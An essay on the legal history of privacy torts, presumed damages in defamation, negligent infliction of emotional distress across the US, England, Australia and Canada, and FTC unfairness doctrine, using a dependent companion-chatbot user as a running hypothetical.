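By the late nineteenth century, photographers could take people's pictures without their knowledge, and newspapers were filling columns with gossip about private households. In *The Right to Privacy*, the Boston lawyers Warren and Brandeis (1890) argued that such invasions of privacy could cause more pain than bodily injury. Libel law offered no remedy, because it protected reputation and much of the gossip was true. They conceded that the common law, unlike Roman law, gave no remedy for mere insult or wounded feelings.

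Warren and Brandeis found a way around this in cases about unpublished work. English judges had stopped people from publishing private letters and, in *Prince Albert v. Strange* (1849), a catalog describing etchings that Queen Victoria and her husband had made for their own pleasure. The judges mostly said they were protecting property. Warren and Brandeis disagreed, giving the example of a man who writes in his diary that he and his wife dined apart one evening. The note has no literary value, and he wants to protect the fact itself. They concluded that the courts had really been protecting an "inviolate personality".

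Warren and Brandeis left Lord Wensleydale's rule in place and proposed a new wrong, invasion of privacy. Once the law recognized that wrong, the rule on parasitic damages would allow compensation for the suffering it caused. They wanted substantial damages to be available without proof of special damage, as in libel, and rejected truth and good intentions as defenses. They excluded matters of public interest and, probably, spoken gossip, which they thought usually did little harm.

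Richards and Solove (2010), in *Prosser's Privacy Law*, call this a creative reading of the precedents. In 1902, New York's highest court rejected the idea and refused a remedy to a young woman whose picture a flour company had used in its advertising. After a public outcry, the state legislature created a remedy by statute.

Paolo Pavesich had better luck in Georgia. His photographer gave a negative of his portrait to an insurance company's Atlanta agent without his consent, as Allen (2012) recounts in *Natural Law, Slavery, and the Right to Privacy Tort*. The agent ran the portrait in a newspaper advertisement as an example of a sensible insurance buyer, beside a picture of a sickly, ill-dressed man. Pavesich had never bought a policy from the company. In *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co.* (1905), the Supreme Court of Georgia compared a man in his position to a slave with a merciless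 master and held that he could recover without proving special damage. In *Goodyear Tire & Rubber Co. v. Vandergriff* (1936), a Georgia court conceded that it would be difficult to trace such damage to a published picture. That difficulty was also one of the justifications for presuming harm in libel.

These early cases concerned advertising more than press gossip. Between the wars, courts also began to hold people liable for disclosing true facts. In Kentucky, a doctor won such a case against a man who had put up a sign saying the doctor owed him $49.67.

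### Prosser's four torts

In 1960 William Prosser sorted hundreds of conflicting privacy decisions into four torts. He had once expected the tort of intentional infliction of emotional distress to absorb them all, but he now thought the four shared little except a name. As chief reporter of the second Restatement, he wrote the four torts into it, and most courts still start from that text. The table follows the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Second, Torts, § 652* (1977) and its companion section on false light.

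| Tort | What the defendant does | The injury | What the plaintiff shows in place of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Intentionally intrudes on somebody's seclusion or private affairs, for example by tapping a telephone | Lost solitude, even if nobody uses the information | The intrusion would be highly offensive to a reasonable person |
| Appropriation | Uses somebody's name or likeness for his own benefit | Lost control over the use of one's identity | The unauthorized use itself, with no test of offensiveness |
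| Disclosure | Gives publicity to private facts | Exposure of one's private life | The matter would be highly offensive to a reasonable person and is of no legitimate public concern |
| False light | Gives publicity to a misleading picture of somebody | A false public image | The picture would be highly offensive to a reasonable person, and the defendant knew it was false or was reckless about that |

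Under both the offensiveness test for privacy and the outrage test for intentional infliction, jurors judge the defendant's conduct rather than the plaintiff's state of mind. But a privacy plaintiff does not also have to prove severe distress. If the supervisor had opened Harris's private mail instead of mocking his stutter, Harris could have won without showing how much worse his nerves had become. Under the Restatement, he could have recovered for the invasion itself, and for any distress he proved that was of a kind that normally results from such an invasion.

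These torts offer little to the dependent user of a companion app. If staff at the company read conversations that it had promised to keep private, she might have a claim for intrusion, but she probably agreed to terms that allowed them to. If the company passed her confessions to one advertiser, that would not be disclosure in Prosser's sense, which requires publicity. Unlike publication in defamation, publicity means telling the public at large or so many people that the matter is sure to become public. None of the four torts covers harm she suffers from the chatbot's replies.

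Richards and Solove blame Prosser for much of this narrowness. They argue that he distrusted the privacy torts and fixed them in four rigid categories, which left courts without a guiding principle for new technology. White instead stresses the constitutional rulings that began in 1964. His explanation works better for disclosure and false light, which impose liability for publication, but Richards and Solove have the stronger case on intrusion, because that wrong is complete before anyone publishes anything.

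### Presumed damages and free speech

L. B. Sullivan, a city commissioner who oversaw the police in Montgomery, Alabama, sued *The New York Times* over a 1960 advertisement that criticized the treatment of civil rights protesters. The advertisement contained some errors and did not name him. A jury awarded him $500,000, although he did not try to prove a financial loss and none of his witnesses said they had believed the charges against him. Others were suing in Alabama over the same advertisement. Presumed damages let local juries punish criticism they disliked.

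In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court held that a public official must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term does not refer to spite. The proof must be clear and convincing, a higher standard than the preponderance of the evidence. Recklessness requires that the publisher was highly aware that the statement was probably false, so failure to investigate does not prove it by itself. The Court later extended the test to public figures, such as celebrities and prominent campaigners, and in 1967 to false light claims, in a case about a family held hostage by escaped convicts.

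Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer who was neither an official nor a public figure, represented the family of a youth whom a policeman had killed. The magazine of the John Birch Society, an anti-communist group, called him a "Leninist", implied that he had a criminal record and portrayed him as an architect of a plot to frame the policeman. Gertz had played no part in the prosecution, and the managing editor had not checked the article. A jury awarded Gertz $50,000, but the trial judge set the award aside because Gertz had not proved actual malice.

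In *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), the US Supreme Court ruled that states could let private people win defamation suits without proving actual malice, but could no longer hold publishers and broadcasters liable without any fault. Most states chose to require negligence, or failure to take reasonable care over the truth. Plaintiffs who did not prove actual malice could recover only for actual injury. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the majority, called defamation law "an oddity of tort law" for allowing damages without evidence of loss, and he thought presumed damages invited juries to punish unpopular opinions.

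In *Gertz*, Powell defined actual injury broadly to include lost standing in the community, personal humiliation and mental anguish. The plaintiff needed evidence of these harms but did not have to put a dollar value on them. Two years later, in *Time, Inc. v. Firestone*, the Court confirmed that a state could let a plaintiff recover for anguish alone, even though she had dropped her claim for lost reputation. Plaintiffs could therefore recover for anguish, which is easier to prove, in place of the damage to reputation that defamation law was created to remedy. The bookkeeper whom nobody will hire can describe her sleepless nights to a jury, but she may get nothing for the jobs she was denied.

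Justice Byron White, dissenting, defended the old presumption because the harm was almost certain and hard to prove. He also argued that a publisher is never blameless when it circulates a falsehood it did not have to publish. His objection has force when the victim cannot trace her losses, but it does not resolve the problem in *Sullivan*, where a jury could presume enormous harm from words that perhaps nobody had believed. Gertz himself eventually benefited from the presumption. At a second trial he proved actual malice, and the jury awarded him $100,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages.

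The Court drew back from *Gertz* in *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985). A credit-reporting agency had told five subscribers that a Vermont building contractor was bankrupt. A 17-year-old the agency paid to read court filings had mistaken a former employee's bankruptcy for the contractor's. The jury awarded $50,000 in compensatory damages and $300,000 in punitive damages. The justices upheld the award five to four, without a majority opinion. Under the decision, a state may allow presumed damages without proof of actual malice when the statement does not concern a public matter.

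### Rights violated without a proven injury

Two Chicago students asked a court to presume injury, as courts did in defamation cases. Each had received a 20-day suspension without a proper hearing in the 1973–74 school year, Jarius Piphus because his principal thought he had caught him with marijuana, and Silas Brisco because he had refused to take off an earring. They sued over the violation of their constitutional right to due process. They offered no evidence of distress, but argued that unfair treatment by the government always hurts.

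In *Carey*, the US Supreme Court tested this argument against the two reasons for presuming harm in defamation. A student might feel no distress over a missing hearing, and might not know he was entitled to one until he saw a lawyer. The justices also saw no special difficulty in proving distress, since a plaintiff can describe what happened and others can observe his behavior. They also raised a problem of causation, because a student who deserved his suspension might be upset about the punishment itself, for which the school owed him nothing. If the suspensions were justified, the students would receive at most one dollar in nominal damages.

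Someone dependent on a chatbot who sought presumed damages would face all three objections. Many people use companion apps without obvious harm, and her friends and relatives could testify about how she has changed. She may also have turned to the chatbot because she was already unhappy.

### England's serious-harm test

English courts kept the presumption of damage long after *Gertz*, but they began to reject claims where the harm was minimal. In 2005 the Court of Appeal threw out a Saudi businessman's claim against the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal* because only five people in England and Wales had seen the article. Parliament went further in section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013, under which a statement is defamatory only if its publication "has caused or is likely to cause serious harm" to the claimant's reputation. A company that trades for profit must show that the harm has caused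 or is likely to cause it serious financial loss.

Bruno Lachaux, a French aerospace engineer, brought the case that settled what this meant. In 2014 British newspapers printed allegations that he had abused his wife during their marriage in the United Arab Emirates and had taken their son from her without justification. His lawyers argued that a judge should decide from the words alone how serious the harm was, as under the old presumption. The newspapers argued that he had to prove serious harm as a fact.

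The UK Supreme Court agreed with the newspapers about the law. Lord Sumption reasoned that "has caused" refers to something that actually happened, so a court must consider how many people read the words and how they reacted. Otherwise a grave accusation that reached a handful of people, none of whom believed it, would be defamatory, and the Act would have changed very little.

Lachaux still won, because the trial judge had inferred serious harm from the scale of publication, the gravity of the allegations, and evidence that at least one person who knew him had seen them and that others probably had or would. He did not have to call readers as witnesses to say that they thought less of him. The judgment also counted harm to his reputation among strangers who might meet him later. The test is therefore much easier to meet when a statement appears in a national newspaper than when it is sent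 to a few friends.

Under the old common law, defamation plaintiffs had to prove neither fault nor injury. American courts have largely limited the presumption of injury to plaintiffs who prove serious fault, except when the statement concerns a private matter. English courts still do not require proof of fault, but since 2013 they have required proof of injury. A publisher there can defend itself by showing, for instance, that the statement was true.

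The difference would matter to a school caretaker whom a village newsletter falsely accuses of stealing from a disaster appeal. The forty households that receive the newsletter all know him and none believes the accusation, but he cannot sleep for months. In most American states he could recover damages for his distress if he proved that the editor had been careless, and if the editor had knowingly lied, a jury could also presume damage to his reputation. In England he would probably lose despite his distress, because the accusation did not make anyone think less of him.

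## Careless conduct that causes mental harm, 1888 to 2024

In the 1880s a newspaper had to pay damages for libel even if the words had done no harm, but a railway that carelessly frightened a woman into a miscarriage did not have to pay. In the Australian colony of Victoria, a gatekeeper carelessly let Mary Coultas and her husband drive their buggy over a railway crossing, and a train nearly hit them. She fell ill from the shock and miscarried. In *Victorian Railway Commissioners v Coultas* (1888), the Privy Council overturned her award of damages. Sir Richard Couch reasoned that a shock from "mere sudden terror" was not an ordinary consequence of a gatekeeper's mistake, and that allowing such claims would open a wide field for imaginary ones.

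Kelly and Goold, in *Who's Afraid of Imaginary Claims*, point out that the Privy Council misdescribed Coultas's injury as terror without physical injury, although she had miscarried. Doctors of the time also regarded nervous shock itself as a physical condition. Some railway passengers developed tremors and paralyses days or weeks after collisions that had barely bruised them, and doctors attributed this "railway spine" to a disturbance of the spine or nerves.

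New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, rejected a similar claim in *Mitchell v. Rochester Railway Co.* (1896). On April 1, 1891, Annie Mitchell was waiting to board a streetcar in Rochester when the horses pulling another car swerved and stopped with her standing between their heads. The horses did not injure her directly, but she lost consciousness from fright and miscarried. The judges assumed that the driver had been careless but still ruled against her. They reasoned that since she could not sue for fright, she could not sue for its consequences. They also thought the miscarriage was too unusual for anyone to have anticipated, and feared that allowing such suits would bring many claims that plaintiffs could easily fake.

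The argument about fright would also rule out claims that the law allows. A pedestrian whom a careless cyclist brushes against has no claim worth bringing for the brush, but if she falls and breaks a hip, she can sue for the hip. The fear of faked claims lasted longer and underlay the impact rule, under which nobody could recover for the effects of a careless fright unless something had physically struck them at the time. *Intentionally and Negligently Inflicted Emotional Distress* (Millard, 1982) reports that lawyers generally trace the American version to *Coultas*. Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge in Massachusetts, admitted that the rule was "an arbitrary exception, based upon a notion of what is practicable."

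Because the impact rule was arbitrary, judges accepted almost any contact. New York courts compensated a streetcar passenger who miscarried after a small light bulb fell on her head, and other people who suffered a slight burn or electric shock. In Georgia in 1928, a circus horse backed up to a spectator and defecated in her lap, and the court counted this as an impact.

### How the impact rule collapsed

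English judges were not bound by the Privy Council and abandoned its position within 13 years. In *Dulieu v White* (1901), a careless driver sent a horse-drawn van through the wall of a London pub while the landlord's pregnant wife was behind the bar. The van did not touch her, but the shock made her ill and she gave birth prematurely. Mr. Justice Kennedy let the claim proceed. He trusted judges and juries to detect false claims because they already did so in railway cases where the passenger had little or no visible injury. But he limited such claims to people who reasonably feared immediate injury to themselves.

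The Court of Appeal dropped that limit in *Hambrook v Stokes Bros* (1925). A runaway lorry came down a street toward where Mrs. Hambrook knew her children were walking, out of her sight. She miscarried and later died. Lord Justice Bankes imagined two mothers facing the same lorry, one terrified for her child and the other only for herself, of whom only the second could sue under Kennedy's limit.

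Historians commonly attribute the caution of English law to judges' suspicion of mental illness. Kelly and Goold reject this explanation for the period from 1888 to 1943, and their quotations support them. In 1939, for instance, a judge said that nervous shock was as real an injury as a broken limb. Kelly and Goold don't extend the argument to the United States, where the judges in *Mitchell* stated their suspicion openly. They also note that the English judges believed they were compensating damage to the body. This weakens the cases as precedents today, because modern claimants usually allege a mental condition with no known physical basis.

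New York kept its rule until 1961, when its Court of Appeals overruled *Mitchell* by four votes to three in *Battalla v. State*. Carmen Battalla, a child, had ridden a chair lift at a state ski center in 1956. The attendant did not close the safety bar for the ride down, and she became hysterical with fear. Judge Burke, writing for the majority, argued that people could fake an injury after a slight bump as easily as after none, so the rule favored plaintiffs willing to invent a bump over honest ones. He accepted that proof would sometimes be difficult, but thought courts should respond by examining each claim closely.

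Judge Van Voorhis, dissenting, thought that paid experts would persuade juries to blame fright for almost anything, and appended a list of conditions that one author had linked to emotion, including asthma, ulcers and diabetes. He was right that medical causation can be hard to judge, but the impact rule did not make it easier, because proof that a light bulb hit a woman on the head does not show what caused her miscarriage. Battalla's case went back for trial, and in *Battalla v. State* (1966) the New York Appellate Division found that the evidence established the state's negligence.

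By 1982, Millard counted only five of the 51 American jurisdictions, including Florida, that still required a physical impact. Crump's *Evaluating Independent Torts Based upon "Intentional" or "Negligent" Infliction of Emotional Distress* (1992) recounts that passengers on an airliner bound for the Bahamas sued in Florida after three engines failed and the plane landed safely. Florida's Supreme Court rejected their claim in 1990.

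### Physical symptoms and the zone of danger

Most states that gave up the impact rule replaced it with another limit, and many required physical symptoms. The second Restatement, in a section published in 1965, ruled out liability for negligence that caused "emotional disturbance alone", without bodily harm. Under its comments, passing dizziness or vomiting did not count as bodily harm, but long-continued nausea or headaches could amount to illness, as could repeated attacks of hysteria in some cases.

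Michigan adopted a version of this test in *Daley v. LaCroix* (1970). A car left the road and snapped a utility pole, and the falling power lines caused an explosion in the Daley family's house. Estelle Daley was not injured by the blast, but she lost weight, became extremely nervous and could not do her housework. The state's Supreme Court required "definite and objective physical injury" and held that a jury could find it in these symptoms. Most seriously distressed people could probably have met this standard with some help from a doctor. Justice Traynor's objection in *Siliznoff* to requiring a bodily symptom applied here too.

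Other states required the plaintiff to have been in the zone of danger, meaning close enough to the accident to be at risk of bodily injury. This is roughly Kennedy's limit in *Dulieu*. The rule treats the fright as part of a physical accident that nearly happened, so it adds nothing to the duty a driver already owes everyone near the road.

The rule was hardest on parents. In *Waube v. Warrington* (1935), a mother watched from her window as a car killed her child on the highway, and died soon afterward, allegedly from the shock. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected her husband's suit because she had been safe indoors.

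### Relatives who see the injury

In September 1964 a driver named David Legg struck and killed Erin Dillon, a small child, as she crossed a road in California. Her mother and sister saw it. The trial judge dismissed the mother's claim because she had been outside the zone of danger, but let the sister's continue because she may have been a few yards closer. In *Dillon v. Legg* (1968), the Supreme Court of California called this a "hopeless artificiality". It held, four to three, that a driver can owe a duty to a bystander whose shock is reasonably foreseeable. Judges were to consider whether the bystander was near the scene, saw the accident directly instead of hearing about it later, and was closely related to the victim.

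These were guidelines, and over the next 20 years California judges applied them differently. Some let parents recover if they had arrived just after an accident, and others did not. The court also had to decide which relationships counted as close. In 1988 it rejected the claim of a man whose partner had died in a car accident, because the couple lived together but had not married.

*Thing v. La Chusa* (1989) replaced the guidelines with firm conditions. Maria Thing was nearby when a car hit her son, but did not see or hear the collision. Her daughter told her, and she ran to the road, where she found him bloody and unconscious and thought he was dead. The court rejected her claim. Since then, bystanders in California have been able to recover damages for emotional distress only if they are closely related to the victim, are at the scene and aware at the time that the victim is being hurt,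 and suffer serious distress beyond what a stranger would feel.

Justice David Eagleson reasoned that on a clear day a court can "foresee forever". Every serious injury distresses somebody, so foreseeability alone would not limit liability. That is a good argument for having some line, but it doesn't explain why the line should run between a mother who hears the brakes and one who arrives a minute later. The court accepted that any line would be arbitrary in some cases but thought certainty mattered more. Crump notes that Wisconsin, which had rejected the claim in *Waube*, abandoned the zone-of-danger rule in 1994 in a case brought by a mother who had not seen her son's accident.

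Hawaii had gone further than California and then drawn back. In 1970 its Supreme Court allowed recovery for serious mental distress generally. Five years later it rejected a claim over a man in California who died of a heart attack after hearing by telephone that members of his family had been killed in Honolulu. The court held that he had been too far away. In 1981 it let a family recover for distress after they learned by telephone that their dog had died, having overheated in a state quarantine station's van on the same island as the family.

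### Hillsborough and the English conditions

In 1982, England's House of Lords first allowed a claim for mental harm by someone who had not been at the accident. Mrs. McLoughlin reached the hospital about two hours after a road accident, where she learned that one of her children was dead and saw her husband and two other children injured and distressed. The judges treated what she saw as part of the accident's aftermath.

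The courts had to set limits on liability for mental harm after the disaster at Hillsborough, a football stadium in Sheffield, on April 15, 1989. The police let too many people into the pens behind one goal, and 95 people had died in the crush by the time of the lawsuit. Broadcasters showed scenes from the ground on live television. Ten relatives of spectators sued for psychiatric illness in *Alcock and Others v Chief Constable of South Yorkshire Police*, which the House of Lords decided in 1991. The police had already admitted negligence toward the people who were killed or hurt, so the House of Lords had to decide whether they also owed a duty to the relatives.

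All ten claimants lost. The judges required a close tie of love and affection with the victim. They presumed this tie for parents, children and couples, but siblings had to prove it. Claimants also had to be close in time and space to the event or its immediate aftermath, and to perceive it with their unaided senses. Brian Harrison was in the stadium and watched the pens where he knew his two brothers were. Both died, but he had offered no evidence that he was especially close to them. Mr. and Mrs. Copoc, whose son died, had the required tie but had seen the disaster on television. Robert Alcock identified his brother-in-law's bruised body at about midnight, which was too late to count as the immediate aftermath.

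Hocking and Smith's *From Coultas to Alcock and Beyond* quotes Lord Oliver's explanation that grief and the care of injured relatives are "ordinary and inevitable incidents of life" that people must bear without compensation. Police officers who had tended the victims then sued as employees and rescuers. They lost in *Henry White & Ors v Chief Constable of South Yorkshire & Ors* (1998), partly because it would have looked wrong to pay them when the bereaved families had received nothing.

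For the next 25 years, courts disagreed about whether relatives could claim for the mental harm of watching someone die because a doctor had missed a disease. *Paul and another v Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust* (2024) concerned two girls who saw their father collapse and die in the street, allegedly because a hospital had failed to diagnose his heart condition. The UK Supreme Court heard their claim with those of two other families and rejected all three by six votes to one. To claim, a relative must now have witnessed an accident, which the court defined as an unexpected and unintended event that causes injury, or a risk of it, by violent external means.

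The majority reasoned that an accident is a discrete event, so a court can easily decide who was there, whereas a disease may develop over months or years. The judges also reasoned that people at the scene of an accident may fear for themselves, and that compensating that fear but not their fear for a child beside them would be arbitrary. Finally, they did not think a doctor's responsibilities extended to shielding the patient's family from the sight of death. However, Mawdesley-Thomas (2024) explains in *Paul (and others) v Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust (and others)* that relatives who witness an accident no longer have to prove the "sudden shock" from a "horrifying" event that lower courts had required.

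Lord Burrows, dissenting, would have treated the death itself as the relevant event. He objected that the majority had shut out relatives in virtually every case of medical negligence. Leitch, in *Accidents, Crises, and Events in the Supreme Court*, argues that the precedents did not require an accident and that the concept is less clear than the majority supposed. The argument about shared danger is also hard to reconcile with *McLoughlin*, which the court did not overrule, because a mother who reaches a hospital two hours after a crash has never been in danger from it. According to Bolton (2026), in *Paul v The Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust*, the claim over the father's death went to trial in December 2025 and the judge dismissed it, so the daughters would have lost in any case.

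### People harmed directly

A doctor at a Kaiser hospital in California wrongly told Valerie Molien that she had syphilis, and the staff told her to have her husband, Stephen, tested. He tested negative. By then each suspected the other of an affair, and the marriage broke up. Stephen Molien had been in no physical danger and had seen no accident.

In *Molien v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1980), the Supreme Court of California let the husband sue. It called him a direct victim of the hospital's carelessness, because the staff had sent him for the test and could easily foresee that the diagnosis would harm the marriage. The court also abolished the requirement of physical injury, reasoning that it admitted trivial claims if there was a physical symptom, excluded serious claims if there was none, and encouraged exaggeration. Plaintiffs had to prove distress so serious that a reasonable person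 could not adequately cope with it.

"Direct victim" was a loose category. Crump objects that carelessness, unlike malice, is not aimed at anyone, so everyone it upsets can claim to be a direct victim. California's court came to agree that foreseeable distress was not enough for a claim. In 1989 it let two mothers sue a therapist who had molested their sons, but only because the mothers were also his patients. By 1993 it was saying that negligent infliction of emotional distress was not a separate tort and that the defendant must have owed the plaintiff a duty from some other source, such as their relationship.

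Texas retreated further from the negligence claim in *Boyles v. Kerr* (1993). A young man and his friends had secretly videotaped him having sex with a woman and shown the tape to others. She could have won for invasion of privacy or intentional infliction, but her lawyers pursued only negligence, which his parents' homeowner's insurance covered. The Texas Supreme Court overturned her award and held that there is no general duty to avoid carelessly causing distress. Crump, who represented the young man on appeal, regards the case as proof that the negligence claim encourages people to relabel deliberate wrongs as carelessness. His point about insurance is a good one, but it concerns plaintiffs who could have sued for a more serious wrong, whereas Stephen Molien had no other claim.

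### The Supreme Court and the railroads

A 1908 federal statute lets railroad workers sue their employers for negligence, and in the 1990s the US Supreme Court had to decide whether it covered mental harm. James Gottshall's crew was replacing track for Conrail, a freight railroad, on a very hot day when his friend Richard Johns collapsed. The supervisor ordered the men back to work. Johns died of a heart attack, and the crew had to keep working for hours beside his covered body. Gottshall developed severe depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. Alan Carlisle, a Conrail train dispatcher whose case the Court heard at the same time, had suffered a breakdown after years of long shifts and too few staff.

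A federal appeals court had sided with both men, asking mainly whether their injuries were genuine and foreseeable. In *Gottshall* (1994), the Supreme Court rejected that approach because it would not prevent unlimited liability, and adopted the zone of danger test instead. The Court reasoned that Congress had passed the statute to address the physical hazards of railroads, and that some courts had already recognized the test by 1908. Carlisle lost because nobody had put him at risk of a collision. The Court sent Gottshall's case back to the appeals court to consider whether he had been in danger. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, pointed out that Congress had meant the statute to be more generous to workers than the common law.

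In *Metro-North Commuter Railroad v. Buckley* (1997), the US Supreme Court had to decide what counts as an impact. Michael Buckley, a pipefitter, had spent about an hour each working day for three years removing insulation in the steam tunnels of Grand Central Terminal. Asbestos dust covered the crew so thickly that people called them the snowmen. Buckley feared cancer, and his experts thought the exposure had raised his risk of dying from it by as much as five percentage points, but he had no symptoms.

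Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the Court, held that contact with a substance that might cause disease years later was not a physical impact. He reasoned that such contact is common, that judges would struggle to tell a serious fear from an ordinary worry, and that the money might run out before workers who later developed cancer could collect. Ginsburg thought that Buckley had plainly suffered an impact but agreed that he had not proved severe distress, since he had kept working and never sought treatment. In 2003 the Court held that workers who already had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, could recover for their fear of cancer as an ordinary item of parasitic damages.

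### Undertakings and relationships

Since 2012 the third Restatement has sorted these decisions into two sections. Under section 48, a person who carelessly causes someone a sudden and serious bodily injury is liable to the victim's close family members if they perceive the event as it happens and suffer serious emotional harm. This is close to the rule in *Thing*.

Section 47 covers people harmed directly. It imposes liability for carelessness that causes serious emotional harm in two situations. In the first, the carelessness put the plaintiff in danger of immediate bodily harm. This keeps the zone-of-danger rule but does not require physical symptoms. In the second, the carelessness occurred in certain kinds of activity, undertaking or relationship where it is "especially likely to cause serious emotional harm." Hedgepeth won his appeal over the false HIV diagnosis under a rule of the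 second kind, which the court took from a draft that used the phrase "serious emotional disturbance" instead of "serious emotional harm."

Courts had been making exceptions of this sort for more than a century. In 1881 the Texas Supreme Court held that a man could recover damages from a telegraph company after he missed his mother's funeral because it had failed to deliver the news of her death. Many other states rejected this rule, but courts almost everywhere compensated families for the mishandling of a corpse. In *Lott v. State* (1962), a New York hospital switched the tags on the bodies of an Orthodox Jewish woman and a Catholic woman. The undertaker embalmed the Jewish woman and laid a crucifix and rosary with her, and both families recovered damages.

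The best-known case of a false death notice is *Johnson v. State* (1975). A New York state hospital had two patients named Emma Johnson. When one died, the hospital telegraphed the living patient's sister, who told the patient's daughter. The daughter arranged a funeral, looked into the coffin at the wake, and saw a stranger. Her mother was alive in another part of the hospital. New York's highest court awarded the daughter damages for her distress even though she had no physical injury, reasoning that a false death notice is so likely to cause genuine distress that a fraudulent claim is unlikely.

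One explanation for these cases is the likelihood of mental harm. Crump prefers the explanation that the undertaker has accepted a contract-like duty to look after the family's feelings, and thinks a claim for breach of contract would often work as well. The two explanations usually lead to the same result, but only likelihood explains the award to the daughter in *Johnson*, who had no contract with the hospital and had not even received the telegram. The contract explanation has the advantage of limiting who can sue. If likelihood were enough, every parent of a badly injured child could sue, even one who did not see the accident.

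Judges therefore have to decide which relationships belong on the list, and they sometimes disagree. In 1984 the same New York court rejected a claim by parents whose newborn had been abducted from a hospital nursery and was missing for more than four months. The court said the hospital owed its duty to the baby, not to the parents. Wyoming's Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Larsen v. Banner Health System* (2003), a suit by a mother and daughter who were separated for 43 years because a hospital had switched two babies at birth. Few events are more likely to cause serious distress than losing a newborn, so the Wyoming decision fits the rule's stated purpose much better.

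The Restatement leaves the choice of categories to judges, so a plaintiff with a new kind of relationship, such as a user's with a companion app, cannot know whether the relationship qualifies until an appeals court decides.

### The need for a diagnosis

English judges require nearly all claimants to show a psychiatric illness, a requirement the American Restatement does not have. Lord Denning said in 1970 that the law gives no damages for grief or sorrow but does compensate "any recognisable psychiatric illness". In a mid-1990s case, a couple visiting their new grandchild were stuck for more than an hour in a crowded hospital lift and suffered panic, breathlessness and sleepless nights. The Court of Appeal awarded them nothing because these were normal human reactions to a frightening experience.

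Australia kept the requirement of a recognized psychiatric illness but gave up most of the others. James Annetts, 16, went to work on a remote cattle station in Western Australia after the employer assured his parents that he would be supervised. The employer sent him to work alone, and he disappeared and died in the desert. His parents learned by telephone that he was missing, and found out months later that he was dead. In 2002 the High Court of Australia held that the employer owed them a duty, although they had experienced no sudden shock and seen no accident. They still had to prove such an illness, and most Australian states have since put that condition into statute.

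Canada's Supreme Court abandoned the requirement to prove a recognized psychiatric illness in *Saadati v. Moorhead* (2017). Mohsen Saadati, a truck driver, had been in five road collisions in six years and sued over the second. The trial judge did not accept any expert diagnosis, but friends and relatives testified that Saadati had gone from funny and energetic to sullen and quick to anger. The judge awarded him 100,000 Canadian dollars. British Columbia's Court of Appeal overturned the award because he had not proved a recognized illness, and the Supreme Court unanimously restored it.

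Justice Russell Brown argued mainly from equality. A person with a sore back can recover without proving which named disorder causes the pain, so a person with an injured mind should not face a stricter test. Psychiatrists wrote their manuals for treatment and research, and they revise them. Post-traumatic stress disorder entered the American manual only in 1980, but people had suffered from it long before. Courts look instead at how badly the claimant is affected. The injury must be "serious and prolonged" and go beyond the ordinary annoyances, anxieties and fears of life. Expert evidence can help to show this but is not essential.

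Defenders of the English rule reply that a diagnosis gives judges a standard that does not depend on how sympathetic they find the claimant, and that it lets insurers settle claims without a trial. Saadati's case shows the risk of not requiring a diagnosis. He had been through five collisions and may have changed for many reasons, and his friends could describe the change much better than they could explain it. But this is a problem of causation, and a named disorder would not have shown which collision was to blame.

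A diagnosis also doesn't measure severity very well. The diagnostic manuals include adjustment disorders, which may pass within months, while a person can be miserable for years without meeting the criteria for any disorder. The Canadian test is better in this respect because it requires courts to consider seriousness and duration directly. It also has other safeguards. In *Mustapha v. Culligan* (2008), a man developed a major depressive disorder after finding a dead fly in an unopened bottle of drinking water. Unlike Saadati, he had a diagnosis, but he lost because a person of ordinary fortitude would not foreseeably have become ill at the sight of a fly.

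The Canadian test depends on witnesses. Saadati's friends and family had known him before the collision and could describe how he changed. A claimant who lives alone, or a chatbot user who has lost touch with her friends, may find it easier to get evidence from a psychiatrist than from people who knew her before the injury.

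## Consumer protection and statutory rights in the United States, 1914 to 2026

A chatbot user who has no diagnosis and no friends left to testify for her has a weak negligence claim, but a government agency could sue the company without mentioning her. Congress created one such agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), in 1914 to stop "unfair methods of competition". The early law protected honest businesses more than their customers. In 1931 the Supreme Court set aside an FTC order against the maker of a supposed obesity cure because the agency had not shown that the misleading advertising hurt any competitor. In 1938 Congress also banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", which let the FTC act for consumers directly.

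### Deception and unfairness

A practice can be deceptive, unfair or both. Under a 1983 FTC policy statement, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and concerns something that would affect their choices. If a company advertised a companion app as "approved by child psychologists" when no psychologist had looked at it, the FTC could act on the first day of the campaign, because it does not have to show that anybody believed the claim or was harmed.

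A practice can also be unfair when the seller tells the truth, so the FTC needs a test other than deception to separate wrongful practices from merely unpopular ones. In the 1970s, according to a speech that the FTC later published, the agency misused its power over unfair practices to legislate against whatever it thought violated public policy, and Congress objected. In a letter to two senators, the FTC (1980) tied unfairness to injury that is substantial, that consumers could not reasonably avoid, and that the benefits of the practice do not outweigh.

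The commissioners were mostly concerned with financial harm. They accepted that risks to health and safety could also be substantial injuries, but wrote that emotional impact "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair." They were responding to a suggestion that the FTC might ban advertisements merely for offending some viewers. A footnote left a narrow exception for extreme cases where tangible injury was also clear, and cited a federal law against harassing late-night calls by debt collectors.

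Elsewhere in the letter, emotional pressure matters because it is used to get people's money. The commissioners cited a dance studio whose teams of salesmen would not let customers leave the room until they signed a contract, and advertisements that offered fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients. A company that programs its companion app to beg a lonely subscriber not to cancel is doing something similar. The letter has no example comparable to a free app that only makes its user miserable.

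Congress wrote the three-part test into the FTC Act in 1994. It kept the words "substantial injury" without defining them and did not mention emotional harm. It also reduced public policy to supporting evidence, which an agency may consider "with all other evidence", according to the Federal Reserve's guidance for bank examiners. The sentence about emotional impact is therefore FTC policy, not statute, and the agency has sometimes gone beyond it. In 2022 it accused Epic Games, the maker of the video game Fortnite, of an unfair practice for turning on live voice and text chat by default, exposing children and teenagers to bullying, threats and talk of suicide. Epic settled, so no court decided whether psychological harm of that kind is a substantial injury.

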